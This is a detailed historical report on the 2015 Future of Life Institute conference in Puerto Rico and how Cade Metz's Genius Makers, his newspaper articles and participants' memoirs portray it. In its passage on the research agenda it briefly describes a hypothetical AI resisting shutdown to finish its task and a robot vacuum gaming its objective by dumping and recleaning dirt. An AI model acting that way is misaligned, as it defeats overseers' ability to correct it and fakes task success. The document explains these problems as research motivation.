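# Cade Metz's Genius Makers on the 2015 Puerto Rico AI safety conference

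## What happened at the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015?

"The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" was a private conference on the benefits and dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organiser was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark, the programmer Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the year before. In a review of FLI's year titled *2015*, Conn (2015) put attendance at about 80.

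The journalist Cade Metz recounts the meeting in *Genius Makers* (2021), his history of the people behind modern AI. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis are among the book's main figures, and Metz links the conference to the founding of OpenAI. The organisers barred the press and restricted what participants could repeat, so anyone checking his account has to start with what FLI and the participants wrote at the time.

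### The people, and why they seldom met

Musk ran the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. In October 2014 he had said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" and called for international regulation, as Fortune (2014) reported. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in January 2014, and now led Google's work on general AI. Tegmark was a physics professor at MIT. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and gave money to several groups that studied threats to human survival. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he had argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue a goal that conflicts with human interests and wipe people out in doing so.

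Few AI researchers had engaged with that argument. The charity evaluator GiveWell had been investigating why, but paused when its staff learned of the conference, which they then attended. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) described a very small field. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, each had a budget of about $1 million a year. MIRI's work relied more on mathematics, formal logic and philosophy than most machine learning research did, and few machine learning experts worked on the problem.

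Some researchers also doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. In this hypothesis, an AI able to improve itself could rapidly pass far beyond human ability. In 2008–09 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, and one of its subgroups reported "overall skepticism" about the idea. GiveWell found much of the published criticism beside the point because the critics wrote about conscious machines with hostile emotions, while Bostrom worried about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal. GiveWell already sympathized with that worry, so its judgment of the critics deserves somewhat less weight. Its description of the gap agrees with that of Conn, who wrote that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference.

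Recent technical progress gave the two groups a reason to talk. The week the open letter came out, CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, published a post describing rapid gains in speech and image recognition and in self-driving vehicles after years of slow progress. Effects on society that had seemed remote now looked pressing, though the post put human-level AI decades or even centuries away.

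### Who organised it and who came

The Future of Life Institute's web page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the fullest account of the arrangements, with the programme, the committee and a captioned group photograph. The scientific organising committee had eleven members, nine of whom worked in AI. Hassabis was a member, which made him one of the conference's hosts, at least on paper. His DeepMind co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, were also members, so DeepMind had more seats than any other organisation. The other six from the field were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Bart Selman of Cornell, Francesca Rossi of Padua, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google. Russell and Norvig had written the standard AI textbook together. The remaining two members were Tegmark and the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Neither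 Bostrom nor anyone from MIRI was on the committee.

According to CSER (2015), FLI organised the event, CSER helped and Tallinn paid for it. FLI's page credits all three together for "funding and organizational support".

FLI also issued a booklet of biographies, *The Future of AI* (2015), which covers 77 people. The caption to the group photograph names 79. Seventy-two people are in both, making 84 in total. Neither document is a fully reliable list of attendees. For example, the booklet omits the writer Sam Harris, who is in the photograph, and includes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who is not. FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre took the photograph, and the person who appears next to him edited him in afterwards. Horvitz and Norvig helped to plan the meeting but are in neither document and probably did not attend. Musk, Hassabis, Tegmark, Tallinn and Bostrom are in both, as is Ilya Sutskever,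 then a research scientist at Google and later a co-founder of OpenAI, so their presence is not in doubt.

### The programme, day by day

Attendees arrived on Friday 2 January and had a reception on a terrace. Saturday morning began with one overview talk on each of four themes. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington spoke on AI and the law, and Brynjolfsson spoke on economics. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), spoke on how and when people might create human-level AI. Researchers also call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Russell gave the last talk of the morning, on the long-term future.

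Lunch followed, then more than two hours that the organisers labelled "free play/breakout sessions on the beach". Sunday had the same free period. This was the time for private conversation, and its only formal trace is the 15 minutes set aside each day for reports from the breakout groups.

Saturday's late session was about the economy, particularly how to gain the wealth AI might create while limiting harm to workers. The speakers were Andrew McAfee of MIT, James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford.

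The subject on Sunday morning was "Creating human-level AI: how and when?" Hassabis, Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious, and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University spoke. The organisers asked only whether human-level AI would come, when, and by what route, such as engineering or copying a whole brain into software. They left questions about what would happen next, whether machines would have goals, and ethics until four o'clock.

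Musk spoke in the four o'clock session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", along with Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn. The organisers asked what outcomes were likely, what people could do now to improve the odds, whether anyone could contain such a system, and whether "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals stay favourable to people, was feasible. The panelists included Legg, Shanahan, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Sessions usually had a few 20-minute talks followed by a panel, so Musk's prepared remarks were probably short. Wired's *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015) also placed him on stage that Sunday afternoon, discussing an intelligence explosion. This matches the programme, but the press was shut out, so the article may have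 relied on the programme.

Musk and Hassabis therefore spoke on the same day but in different sessions, on questions the organisers had deliberately separated. The programme lists no debate between them. Legg was the DeepMind speaker on Musk's panel. After the session, everyone went to a banquet by the beach.

Monday morning covered law and ethics, with talks by Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist; Heather Roff Perkins of the University of Denver, who studied the ethics of autonomous weapons; and David Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor and former consumer-protection official. Kent Walker, Google's general counsel, was on the panel. The main puzzle was liability. The organisers wrote that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 deaths on American roads each year, their makers would face 16,000 lawsuits instead of being thanked. The participants left after lunch.

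Of the 17 scheduled talks, eight were about economics, law or ethics, four were about building human-level AI, and five were about its long-term consequences. Four of those last five made up the session on an intelligence explosion, one of five sessions at the conference. Participants spent at least as much scheduled time on employment and legal questions as on machines surpassing human intelligence.

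### What the confidentiality rules left behind

Under the usual Chatham House Rule, people may use what they hear at a meeting but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used the same name for a different rule, given in its *AI conference* (2015): "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission." This rule was stricter because it covered the content of remarks as well as who made them, but looser because speakers could consent to publication under their own names and FLI itself published who had attended. FLI said the rule and the press ban were meant to encourage "candid and constructive" discussion.

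FLI announced the conference publicly only after it had ended. Galef (2015) announced it in *AI Conference* on 11 January and added that most of the speakers had posted their talks. Robohub (2015), a robotics news site, called the meeting closed, "some would say 'secretive'", and described a "jilted media" left to speculate. Its summary mistakenly listed Norvig among the speakers, though he had no talk on the programme.

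The surviving evidence is good on who attended and what they were supposed to discuss, but patchy on what they said. FLI's page links to slides for 13 of the 17 talks. The exceptions are the talks by Calo, Vladeck, Hassabis and Musk. FLI gave no reason, and these speakers may have used no slides or preferred not to post them. The gap still makes it harder to check Metz's story, which centres on Hassabis and Musk. Even a full set of slides would not record what people said on the panels, at the dinners or on the beach.

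### The open letter

The most public result was a letter headed "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". A participant's entry at the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) confirms that it circulated at the conference, and according to Conn "essentially everyone" had signed by the end. The names largely support this. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the letter as *AI Magazine* printed it, came with a list of early signatories that includes at least 65 of the 77 people in FLI's booklet. But signing the letter doesn't prove attendance. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the leading figures in neural networks, and the physicist Stephen Hawking all signed, and none of them is in the booklet or the photograph.

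The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the letter on 11 January, the date of Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). (FLI's current page dates the letter 28 October 2015, which cannot be the release date.) That day, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories. The next day, the news report *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) reported hundreds. The total was nearly 7,000 when *AI Magazine*'s winter 2015 issue went to press, and the counter on FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) now stands at 11,251.

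The letter is mild. The signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily, that each commercial success would draw in more investment, and that the benefits could be huge, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty. They observed that the field had mostly worked on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", and they recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which they explained by writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They did not call for regulation or a slowdown, and they did not mention human extinction or an intelligence explosion. Headlines about the letter were more alarming, and TechCentral.ie's *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI* was typical.

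### The research agenda

The detail was in a longer document attached to the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted it with input from the people at the conference and thanked Hassabis, among many others, for feedback. They published the final version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, in the same issue of *AI Magazine*. Musk's $10 million gift to FLI paid for the grants programme based on this agenda.

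Its short-term part follows the conference programme closely. The economic questions include which jobs machines will take first and what policies would help the people who lose them. The legal ones include autonomous weapons, privacy and the self-driving-car lawsuits, now with 40,000 deaths in place of 32,000. For computer scientists, Russell and colleagues set out four problems:

- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal specification. ("Did I build the system right?")
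- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security: preventing outsiders from manipulating it.
- Control: keeping people able to step in once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

Validity is the least obvious of these. A proof about an AI system shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. The proof can be correct and the result still bad if the assumptions are false in the real world or someone wrote the wrong requirements. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the designer should have asked for a clean floor. It can score well by repeatedly dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

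The long-term part applies the same four headings to systems that might outperform people at most mental work. Russell and colleagues did not claim that such systems were close. They argued that the chance only had to be more than negligible to justify a modest outlay, as with insuring a house against fire. Under the heading of control, they pointed out that a system choosing the best way to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would stop it from finishing. They wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist being switched off. They discussed the intelligence explosion only at the end of the section, where they noted the AAAI panel's scepticism and said the subject deserved more study. Some people had called the agenda anti-AI, a label the three "vigorously" rejected.

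A reader could sign the letter with either self-driving cars or Bostrom's superintelligence in mind and find support in the attachment. GiveWell, whose staff had been in Puerto Rico, admitted in August 2015 that it did not know how many signatories meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI. It saw a reason to take the danger more seriously if they did, and it would also be worried if people well placed to examine the question had signed without looking closely.

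## How does Genius Makers tell the story?

Judging by the order of events, the Puerto Rico meeting probably belongs in chapter 9 of Metz's *Genius Makers*, "Anti-Hype". The chapter is 15 pages long and is headed by a quotation, "He could produce something evil by accident." The contents list doesn't name the speaker, but the danger it describes comes from a man's mistakes more than from a machine. The chapter falls between "Hype" and "Explosion", which takes its heading from a remark about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional at the board game Go.

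Metz's account of the conference itself is harder to establish, because the publisher's excerpt is chapter 1 and the reviews that the publisher quotes do not mention San Juan. These sources do not confirm who he says convened the meeting and why, what he has Musk say, what he has Hassabis and Legg do, how he explains Musk's $10 million gift, how he describes the mood, or what he says followed. They also do not show whether he names a source or gives an endnote for any scene there. Anyone with the hardback can check pages 152 to 166 and the notes, which begin on page 327. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the meeting, said it wanted to identify research directions that would increase the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls".

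Metz's methods, aims and newspaper articles about the same people are better documented than his passage on the conference. They can indicate what he tends to notice, but they don't replace the passage itself.

### How he made the book

Metz drew on about 400 interviews he had done over eight years for Wired and The New York Times, and he did about 100 more for the book. In *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI*, a report on a talk Metz gave for the Computer History Museum, Hackford (2021) traces the idea for the book to an AI system Metz saw in 2016, at least a year after the conference. The organisers had kept reporters out, so Metz almost certainly wasn't in the room and had to rely on what participants remembered or had written down.

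FLI's confidentiality rule limits the value of those memories. An interviewee who followed it could have described their own remarks but said little about anyone else's. Although the book draws on five hundred interviews, the whole scene may come from two or three people.

Chapter 1 is a fair sample of how Metz builds a scene that he did not witness. It begins on 7 July 1958 at the United States Weather Bureau in Washington, where the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt is demonstrating the Perceptron, an early neural network. The machine is as wide as a kitchen refrigerator and twice as deep. It reads cards marked on the left or the right, and after fifty cards it can nearly always tell which is which. Later, over coffee with a newspaper reporter, Rosenblatt picks up a small silver pitcher of cream to explain how a machine might recognise an object. Metz names much of his material in the text,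 including two articles in The New York Times, one in The New Yorker, and a book that Rosenblatt published in 1962. Readers can look these up, but the San Juan scene, unlike this one, had no newspaper reporter in it.

In the same chapter, Metz spends part of one paragraph on the 1956 summer conference at Dartmouth College that established AI as a field. He names the organiser, John McCarthy, lists four topics from the agenda, says where the leading participants went next, and mentions that some of them expected a machine to beat the world chess champion within a decade. He then turns to Marvin Minsky, a participant with "an impish grin" and doubts about neural networks, who had been at school with Rosenblatt. Metz gives the dispute between the two men far more space than the conference. One paragraph about 1956 cannot show how he handled the 2015 conference, but it fits what he has said about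 his aims.

### Whom a book about people leaves out

Metz's acknowledgments describe a book "not about the technology of AI but about the people building it," a line the computer scientist Victor Norman quotes in his review for *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith* (Norman 2022, *Genius Makers*). Metz added that he was lucky his subjects were so interesting, eloquent and different from each other. He has since made a stronger claim for this approach. A central theme of *The People Behind the Machines*, the Wharton business school's summary of an interview with him, is that nobody can understand AI without understanding its creators, a small group with their own personalities and rivalries.

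That approach suits a history of neural networks better than it suits the Puerto Rico conference, where many of the speakers were not building AI. Norman lists twelve researchers as the book's subjects. Three of them, Sutskever, Hassabis and Legg, were in San Juan. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio are also on the list, but the Future of Life Institute did not record them as attending. The other six are Jeff Dean, Li Deng, Ian Goodfellow, Alex Krizhevsky, Andrew Ng and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

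Norman's list includes no economists, lawyers or ethicists, although nearly half of the scheduled talks were on their subjects. It also omits Tegmark, Tallinn, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, to whom the conference owed much of its subject. Norman didn't intend the list to be complete, and he discusses Musk elsewhere in the review, so a missing name doesn't prove that Metz left the person out of chapter 9. Still, an author following the people who build AI has good reason to include Hassabis and leave out Ryan Calo's talk on AI and the law. A reader who knew the conference only through such a book could easily think, wrongly, that it was mostly about superintelligence.

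### The versions in The New York Times

Three years before the book, Metz wrote about Musk's fears at length in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), an article for his newspaper. It begins with a dinner on 19 November 2014, about six weeks before the San Juan meeting. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had invited Musk to his house in Palo Alto, along with two of Facebook's AI researchers and two other executives. They failed to persuade Musk that he was wrong about AI. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," he told them.

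Metz identifies LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and was at the table, as the source for that remark. He also says that neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the dinner in detail. The sourcing is careful, but Musk's words come from someone on the other side of the argument.

The article then moves from the dinner to January 2017 and FLI's second AI conference, at Asilomar in California. Metz calls it a private gathering and says the "heavy hitters of A.I. were in the room", among them LeCun, Bostrom and Hassabis. On the second day Musk sat on a panel of nine. Each panelist was asked whether superintelligence was possible, and all said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said no. The audience laughed, because everyone knew he thought it both possible and very dangerous. Musk later said the world was heading for either superintelligence or the end of civilisation, and when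 someone asked how people could live alongside such machines, he proposed a direct connection between brains and computers. Metz names no source for his account of the panel.

Metz does not mention the Puerto Rico conference, which would have fit between the dinner and Asilomar. The omission matters because the two FLI meetings are easy to confuse. Both were private, Musk spoke about superintelligence at both, and Hassabis and Bostrom attended both. The joke about the microphone comes from the 2017 Asilomar meeting, not the one in San Juan.

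Metz mentions the gift without mentioning the conference. He writes that Musk "in 2015 had donated $10 million" to the institute, and in the next sentence that Musk helped create OpenAI the same year. He does not say that one led to the other. He adds that OpenAI's stated aim of building superintelligence with safeguards "clearly aligned" Musk "with Mr. Bostrom."

Metz is more sceptical of Musk here than the opening suggests. In a part of the article headed "The Imperfect Messenger", he reports that a few weeks after the dinner, and so around the time of the San Juan meeting, Musk called LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Hassabis comes across as the moderate. He considered both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme, and wanted people to use the calm years to prepare for more serious ones.

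Metz also quotes people who thought the whole subject a distraction. At a conference in Palm Springs in March 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Sam Harris, "This is something you have made up." The Times had obtained a recording, which makes this the best-sourced exchange in the article. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, then argued that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the worry was "very much a fringe argument."

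The record of the Puerto Rico conference would have been a useful test of that claim. Most of the organising committee worked in AI. They did not all share Musk's fears, and joining a committee is only weak evidence of alarm, but they evidently thought the question was worth spending a long weekend on. In the article, Metz quotes one of them, Bart Selman, as saying of powerful AI systems that "we cannot understand their impact." Metz introduces him as a Cornell professor and former Bell Labs researcher, but doesn't mention that he helped organise the 2015 meeting and spoke there in the same session as Musk.

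Metz returned to the subject with three colleagues in *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which draws on more than 80 interviews. It begins at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where Musk quarrelled with Larry Page of Google, then goes back to 2010, when Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for a year and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. About two years later, Hassabis had lunch with Musk in the SpaceX cafeteria. Musk said a colony on Mars would be a refuge from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk, who had not thought of that, was speechless, and soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind.

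In this version, Musk learns of the danger from a private remark by Hassabis, years before the San Juan meeting. After Google buys DeepMind, the story moves to the summer of 2015, with the party and then the SpaceX board meeting, and ends with OpenAI. Metz and colleagues explain that Musk built his own laboratory because he was angry at losing DeepMind and sure that Page was wrong. The shortened text printed in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette does not mention the Puerto Rico conference, the open letter, or FLI.

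Newspapers are short of space, so these omissions are weak evidence about the book, but they show that Metz could twice explain Musk's path to OpenAI without the conference. The big scenes in both articles are a dinner, a lunch, a party and a panel, each with Musk and usually one other famous man for him to disagree with. A conference where about 80 people spent three days on unemployment, product liability and the control of advanced AI is much harder to write as a scene, and the obvious way to do it is to follow Musk and Hassabis.

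### What reviewers made of the danger

Most of the published praise is for the storytelling. Penguin Random House's page for Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021) has extracts from newspapers and endorsements from other authors, all favourable, as expected of a publisher's selection. The Financial Times credited Metz with "extensive access and meticulous research". James Fallows, in The New York Times Book Review, thought the book suggested a framework for asking the right questions about AI and its use, and the Los Angeles Times recommended it to policymakers, police and judges. None of the extracts mentions superintelligence or Puerto Rico. Etzioni, whom Metz had quoted in 2018 as a critic of the people who worried about superintelligence, endorsed the book as "the inside story", so he at least did not find it too alarmist to recommend.

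Norman writes more about risk, and found Musk a "surprising figure" to be on the side of caution. He discusses Musk's warnings under Part Three, "Turmoil", along with faked videos of celebrities, Chinese facial recognition, biased training data, and an experiment showing that a few Post-it notes on a stop sign could make a car miss it. Losing control of a superintelligent machine is one worry among many in this summary, and most of the others had already happened or been demonstrated. Norman also quotes the roboticist Sergey Levine, from a late chapter called "Religion", who said that believing AGI was possible took "a leap of faith" and was "something like a religion". A reader who accepts that description will probably see the fear of AGI as a matter of faith too.

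Norman concluded that many of the researchers seemed to care very little about the harm their work might do and to want only fame and fortune, and he wondered whether computer scientists should have to take ethics training. Yet earlier in the same review he reports that DeepMind's founders would sell only to a buyer who accepted a ban on military use and an independent ethics board. The same founders also helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference on making AI safe. Both episodes are hard to reconcile with his conclusion. Either Norman underrated them or Metz gave them less weight than the rivalries.

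Another complaint about the book is that Metz never gives his own assessment of how far AI had advanced. He reports that some researchers thought AGI was near and that others saw no intelligence in the machines at all. This leaves a gap in the Puerto Rico story, because whether Musk was far-sighted or foolish in January 2015 depends largely on which group was right.

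## How do the people who were there remember it?

Few participants have published detailed memories of the Puerto Rico conference. Max Tegmark, who ran it, gives the fullest account, and several other participants appear mainly in his version. Metz's newspaper articles are the safest source to compare with these memories, because it is uncertain what *Genius Makers* says about the meeting.

### What participants wrote in 2015

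Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of CSER, the Cambridge centre that had helped with the conference, wrote about it almost at once. CRASSH published his article in the week of the open letter, and FLI posted a revised version on 1 February. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote that the conference, earlier research and the support for the letter "may make this a pivotal moment" for the field.

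He was more concerned with society than with superintelligence. He asked about jobs, liability for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, all of which were also on the conference programme. He wanted engineers to make AI systems easier to understand and harder to hack, and he pointed to the role of algorithms in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Human-level AI comes up only late in the article.

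Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't name Musk or Hassabis. The most famous person he mentions is Stephen Hawking, who was not there. He was probably more interested in explaining the subject than the occasion. Confidentiality doesn't explain the omissions, since FLI published who had attended. His article is good evidence of what one of the organisers thought the meeting was for, but not of how people behaved, because he doesn't describe any scenes or repeat any remarks.

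The two versions also differ over who organised the conference. The Cambridge version credits FLI and CSER jointly, while the version on FLI's site, from about three weeks later, credits FLI alone.

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 A Year in Review* supports his emphasis on society. It credits the conference and the open letter with inspiring a group of economists and business leaders to publish their own letter, with policy proposals on AI and the economy. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who had spoken in San Juan, led that effort.

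One outsider commented on *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, to ask for highlights. Another hoped that participants would blog about the meeting, "while of course respecting the privacy rules about it."

### Tegmark's account of the meeting

Tegmark (2017) tells the story in *Life 3.0*, his book on the future of AI, briefly in the first chapter and at length in the epilogue. He began the epilogue in high spirits on 9 January 2017, while flying home from FLI's second conference, at Asilomar. He had co-founded FLI, invited the guests, moderated Musk's session and raised the money, so he was as well placed as anyone to know what happened in Puerto Rico and had as much reason as anyone to call it a success.

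Max Tegmark wanted to move the discussion of AI safety "from worrying to working". He wanted people to stop arguing about how afraid to be and agree on research that could start immediately. Many of the AI researchers he knew who had concerns kept quiet, he writes, because they feared looking like "alarmist technophobes". To attract researchers, he chose a beach resort in January, used Jaan Tallinn's money to make the conference free, and gave it the least alarming title he and his colleagues could think of. He also recruited Stuart Russell, who helped bring other leading AI researchers onto the organising committee.

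Tegmark gives a reason for the press ban that is missing from FLI's conference page. In October 2014 Musk spent an hour at MIT talking about space exploration. At the end a student asked about AI, and most of the press reported only Musk's answer about "summoning the demon". Tegmark concluded that journalists had an incentive to "highlight the divisions" when he was trying to build agreement. The ban was therefore partly a reaction to the coverage of Musk. Metz's two newspaper articles focus on Musk's disagreements, which is close to what Tegmark hoped to avoid.

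Max Tegmark writes that "a remarkable consensus emerged" at the conference, and that "perhaps it was a combination of the sunshine and the wine". He also recalls that the audience laughed loudly when Russell, in his talk, mentioned the idea that only Luddites who knew little about AI were worried about it.

The consensus was real but narrow. Nearly everyone signed a letter calling for more research on making AI safe and beneficial, but people could want that research for many different reasons. Tegmark reports that Richard Sutton gave "a passionate defense of digital utopianism", Tegmark's name for the view that digital minds are the natural and desirable next step in evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let them be free. Someone with this view and someone who thinks such minds might wipe out humanity would agree on the need for research and little else.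 The AI researchers also disagreed about timing. In a poll at the conference, their median estimate for when human-level AI would be at least 50% likely was 2055, but some guessed hundreds of years or more.

The absence of Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks also made it easier to reach a consensus. They are Tegmark's main examples of people who thought the worry premature. Ng was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, and Brooks, a roboticist, had told Tegmark in December 2014 that he was "100%" sure human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. Neither man is in the San Juan group photograph, though Ng is in the one from Asilomar.

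Tegmark is probably right that people got on well and agreed on a practical programme. He was looking for agreement, while Metz tends to look for conflict, and Tegmark's own account includes some of both. The sharpest disagreement he records is about whether machines should succeed humanity, and it is not between Musk and Hassabis.

### Hassabis and the others

Tegmark writes that Hassabis was one of the AI leaders who joined the conference's organising committee. Tegmark had visited DeepMind's London headquarters in January 2014, just after Google bought the company. He writes that the better he got to know Hassabis, the more he saw that Hassabis wanted to make AI "beneficial" as well as powerful. He does not describe Hassabis's Sunday morning talk or report any argument between Hassabis and Musk.

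Hassabis seems to have left no public recollection of the meeting. What is known of his part in it comes from the programme, the committee list and a friendly paragraph by his fellow organiser. Any account of what he thought or said there, including Metz's, needs a named source.

Hassabis has been willing to talk about Musk on other occasions. In Readly's *The control key* (2023), a magazine article, he recalls that he and Musk met at a conference in 2012 and "hit it off right away". His account of their talk about Mars and AI in the SpaceX canteen is nearly the same as the one Metz and his colleagues gave in The New York Times that year. Both versions may come from Hassabis, so neither confirms the other, but the similarity shows that Metz reported a private conversation much as one of the two men remembers it.

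Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, may contain a fuller record. The Council on Foreign Relations reports in *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* that Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking with him. If Hassabis has described San Juan to a writer, the book is a likely place to find his account.

Tegmark reports remarks from two other participants. Tallinn, who had agreed to fund FLI at up to $100,000 a year, joked after the conference that this was the best investment he had ever made. Bart Selman emailed to say that he had never seen a "better organized" scientific meeting. Both men had helped put on the conference and were speaking to their host, so their praise is weak evidence of what the other guests thought. Tegmark mentions Shane Legg only in a list of panelists and Sam Harris only in a photo caption.

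### The $10 million gift

Musk's gift to FLI is the best-documented part of the story, and accounts of it differ. Tegmark contacted Musk after Musk tweeted in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". They spoke by phone a few weeks later. Musk agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board, attend the conference and possibly fund a research programme that FLI would announce there.

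On 27 December Tegmark reached Musk on a bad line to Uruguay, and Musk said, "I don't think this is gonna work." He was afraid that a safety programme would create a false sense of security, letting reckless researchers press ahead while only professing concern for safety. This worry is more specific than the general alarm he expresses in Metz's account of the dinner with Mark Zuckerberg. Tegmark argued that the money would bring many more AI researchers into AI safety. After the call dropped, Musk emailed to offer "$5M over three years", and added, "Maybe we should make it $10M?"

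Six days before the conference began, Musk had promised FLI at least $5 million. According to Tegmark, they had settled on $10 million by Sunday, 4 January, during the conference.

The plan nearly failed that day. Fifteen minutes before Tegmark and his colleagues were due to leave for the session on the intelligence explosion, Musk's assistant called to say that Musk might not be able to make the announcement. SpaceX was two days away from a launch in which it hoped to land part of a rocket on a ship at sea, and its staff did not want other news about Musk to distract from the launch. Anthony Aguirre of FLI pointed out that the AI researchers didn't want publicity either. They agreed that Musk would not mention a sum and that Tegmark would invoke the Chatham House Rule to keep the announcement secret for nine days if the rocket reached the space station, and for longer if it exploded on launch.

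When the discussion ended, Tegmark told the panelists to stay in their seats and gave Musk the microphone. Musk said he would donate a large amount to AI safety research and, in Tegmark's words, "brought down the house". A photograph in the book, dated the same day, shows Musk moments later with Tom Dietterich, president of the AAAI. Tegmark says Dietterich shared his excitement.

The public learned of Musk's donation on 15 January, according to Tegmark and the Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015), published the next day. In FLI's announcement, which Siegel reposted in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, Musk notes that leading researchers think AI safety is important, then says, "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M". He had made his offer nearly three weeks earlier, before the open letter went round the conference,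 although his wording suggests that the letter had just persuaded him. The researchers' support may still have mattered to him, but it did not prompt the original offer.

FLI's later notices also didn't connect Musk's gift to the San Juan conference. A week after the announcement, Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, wrote only that Musk had "decided to donate". The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) listed the gift and the conference as separate items. This may be why Metz mentioned the gift in 2018 without the conference, since a reporter who relied on what FLI published in January 2015 would have had no reason to connect them.

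Metz has the sum, the recipient and the year of the announcement right. But he writes that Musk donated the money to FLI, which could suggest that FLI spent it on itself. FLI used it to run a competition for outside researchers. About 300 teams applied, asking for about $100 million in total, and a panel of AI professors and other researchers chose 37 to fund for up to three years. The Open Philanthropy Project, a Californian charity, also contributed money.

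Fortune (2015) reported on 1 July that the grants awarded so far totaled $7 million. That was less than Musk alone had pledged, and about a fourteenth of what the applicants had requested. Musk's first offer had been spread over three years, so FLI may have been keeping some of the money for later rounds.

Tegmark credits the grants with many of the technical papers on AI safety that appeared over the next two years. At a workshop for the grant winners before the Asilomar conference, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi joked that he knew FLI had established a research field once the meetings got boring.

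Tegmark is the main source for everything before 15 January, and he is hardly neutral about Musk. He felt "starstruck" when they first spoke and later thought that Musk "radiated sincerity". But he also says Musk nearly backed out twice, the second time because of a rocket launch, which a fundraiser would have little reason to invent. The public dates also fit his account, which is the best available and gives Musk a larger part in the conference than Metz's articles do. Musk's talk was a small part of the programme, but he was paying for the research that the organisers wanted to start.

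### What changed by 2025

Tegmark and Nick Bostrom both talked about the conference in *The Scouts*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast The Last Invention. The published transcript does not label the speakers, but readers can usually tell from the questions who is answering.

Tegmark recalls that his invitation paired a photograph of a man digging his car out of the snow with one of the beach at the hotel, and asked guests where they would rather be. He calls the debate before the conference "completely dysfunctional". He says people outside the field were worried, while people inside it either ignored them or feared for their funding, and each group thought the other crazy, reckless or unscrupulous. Bostrom remembers academics ignoring the subject completely, and thinks the conference was designed to stop two camps from throwing "grenades over a wall". He too had something at stake,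 since *Superintelligence* had come out months before and he wanted the people building AI to take its argument seriously.

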